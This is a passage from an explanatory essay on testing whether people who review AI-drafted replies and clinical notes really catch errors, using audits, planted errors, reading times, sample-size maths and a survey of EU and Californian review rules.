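The most direct test is for someone else to check finished replies. In Lijo's version, this auditor doesn't know whether AI was involved. At the first shop, where 8% of replies contain errors, an auditor who checked 36 randomly chosen replies would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 36 are correct is 0.92³⁶, or about 5%. At the second shop, the auditor would find no errors.

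If the auditor also checks a random sample of the original drafts, the shop can estimate how many errors its workers catch:

detection rate = 1 − (share of final texts with an error ÷ share of drafts with an error)

At the first shop, 10% of drafts and 8% of final replies are wrong, so the rate is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. The formula assumes that workers don't add errors of their own, but the translation students often did.

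Comparisons like this can also show that review works, which a count of edits cannot. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition.

Auditors can miss errors too, particularly if they expect finished work, as the reviewers in the Czech translation experiment may have done. Omissions are especially hard to notice, so an auditor needs the recording or the customer's original question as well as the final text. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, proposes that for about one note in 20, clinicians write their own short version before reading the AI's. Anything that appears only in the clinician's version is a possible omission from the AI's.

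#### Planted errors

The shop could also insert known errors into some drafts and count how many its workers correct. It would already know where those errors are, so it wouldn't need an auditor to find them. Airport security software does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

But a precise estimate would need many planted errors. If workers correct 12 of 20, the estimated correction rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because people may catch the two kinds at different rates, as the professional translators did.

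A planted error could reach a customer or patient, so the software would have to hold back every reply in which one remains uncorrected. This is easy in email but awkward in live chat. For medical messages, it would be safer to use invented patients, as Biro and colleagues did, although physicians who know that a case is invented may check it differently.

#### Time spent reading

Very short review times are the most informative. According to Yazdany's slides, the average progress note written with a scribe was 5,961 characters. That is roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Lee describes a physician who signs a note in five seconds between patients, which is too little time to read a note of that length.

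Long times are much weaker evidence, because a note can stay open while the doctor takes a phone call. People who found the hidden defect in the programming experiment did take longer, but they spent part of that time fixing it. The shop would learn more by recording whether the worker opened the refund policy before sending a refund reply. Its software could do this with no extra work from her.

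Many organisations don't have even this much. Medical Economics reported in September 2026 that UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. In the same article, Wachter, who co-wrote a paper on the limits of clinician vigilance, doubts that anyone who has just seen 49 perfect notes will be fully attentive to the fiftieth.

#### Comparing workers on similar drafts

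At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 34.4% of the words in ear, nose and throat notes, compared with 8.3% in family practice notes. The scribe may have been worse at drafting ear, nose and throat notes, or those specialists may have been fussier. Only 21 notes came from that specialty, so one or two physicians may account for the difference.

Cho and colleagues divided 207 clinicians into groups by how much they edited, and the groups did not differ significantly by specialty. Four clinicians had left the medical and everyday terms that the researchers tracked unchanged in every section, while 28 had edited very heavily. An audit could sensibly start with those four, though some may just have had easy cases.

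A support desk can compare workers more fairly by assigning drafts at random, because over enough drafts each worker gets about the same share of wrong ones. If most workers correct the refund period in 5% of refund replies and one corrects it in 1%, the difference is unlikely to come from the drafts.

The shop can also give the same drafts to two workers who don't see each other's edits. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and they have 6 in common. The first worker found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If so, her 12 are 60% of the total, and the drafts contain about 20 errors:

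estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the two workers found 16 errors, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the errors one worker misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Fluent errors that both are likely to miss break this assumption, so more than four probably remain.

### How many clean audits are enough?

Showing that almost no errors remain takes far more audits than finding a serious problem. If a share *p* of texts contains an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen texts are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the auditor needs enough clean texts to bring this chance down to 5%:

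*n* ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − *p*) is close to *p* when *p* is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 0.85% is Lijo's threshold for giving up checking. To show that its drafts meet this threshold, a shop must audit them before anyone edits them, because the final replies might be clean only because someone checked them.

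This test is demanding even for a good model. If only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, the chance that 352 in a row are correct is 17%. An auditor who finds one error can still support the same claim by checking about 560 drafts in total and finding no other errors.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor never misses an error. An auditor who catches only half of them would need to check about 700 drafts without finding an error. The result applies only to the kind of draft in the sample, so 352 correct replies about opening hours are no evidence about replies on refunds. The count should start again after a model update or a change of policy.

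A small shop that gets ten refund questions a day would need more than a month to complete 352 audits, even if someone checked every draft. Taobao gets enough requests to collect 352 drafts in minutes, but a person would still have to check them.

### Surveillance, gaming and lost time

A system that records how long each worker looks at each draft monitors the worker as much as the AI. Workers may reasonably fear that their employer will use the figures to discipline them, and planted errors can feel like traps. The shop can ease some of these concerns by reporting results only for the whole desk, which is enough to show whether oversight works.

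Figures for individual reviewers are often too imprecise to judge them fairly. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot rated a median of 11 drafts each. At the pilot's rate of serious errors, 11 drafts would contain about 0.6 on average, so many physicians would have had none to catch.

Workers can also change their behaviour to suit a measure. If the shop sets a target for edits, workers can meet it with trivial changes, such as "Hello" to "Hi". If it sets a minimum reading time, they can leave the window open and do something else. Blind audits are harder to game because workers don't know which replies the auditor will read, so the easiest way to do well is to get the replies right. Planted errors become less useful once workers learn what they look like.

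Audits take time from other work, and people may not keep them up. Most of the UC Davis physicians rated fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to, even though entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds and the project team sent repeated reminders. The proposal in *Beyond Time Saved* would take more work, since a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would write one extra short note every day. But a hospital doesn't need every doctor to do this all the time. It could audit a random sample each month, and a larger one after an update or a sudden change in edits.

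### What the law asks

A law could require evidence, for example from audits, that reviewers usually catch errors when drafts contain them. It couldn't sensibly require every review to find an error, because many drafts are correct and reviewers would start making needless changes. The main rules on human review in the EU AI Act and in California's AB 3030, a law on messages to patients, require neither.

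| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Required record of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | A design that lets people oversee and override the system | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | Automatic logs of events | Who verified the results, but only for remote biometric identification |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | A disclosure, unless someone has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | None specified |
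| California AB 3030 | AI-generated messages about a patient's health | A disclaimer, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message | None specified |

Articles 12 and 14 apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that assesses job applicants. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting refund replies, ordinary translations or routine code. Whether an AI medical scribe counts as high-risk depends largely on its status under medical device law. Both articles were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone this to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

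Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard or reverse the output. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter could meet these conditions and still approve every AI-written assessment without reading it.

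Article 12 doesn't fill this gap. The logs it requires must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article doesn't mention edits, so a company could keep detailed logs of what the AI produced without storing what the recruiter changed. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them, though it doesn't show how carefully they checked.

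Article 50's duty to disclose AI-generated text has applied since 2 August 2026. A news site that publishes an AI-written story on an election must say so, unless the story has both been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Article 50 doesn't define how thorough the review must be. Editorial responsibility gives the publisher a reason to take care, because readers and courts will know whom to blame for an error, but this helps only if somebody discovers the error.

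Since 1 January 2025, AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and how to reach a human. It doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills. The requirement also doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, but the law doesn't define a review or require a record of one.

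The exemption makes sense if the provider catches the errors, but many of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation sent faulty drafts unedited. If they had read the drafts first and the patients had been real people in California, the exemption would probably have applied, and the parent of the child with ketoacidosis would not have been told that AI wrote the message.
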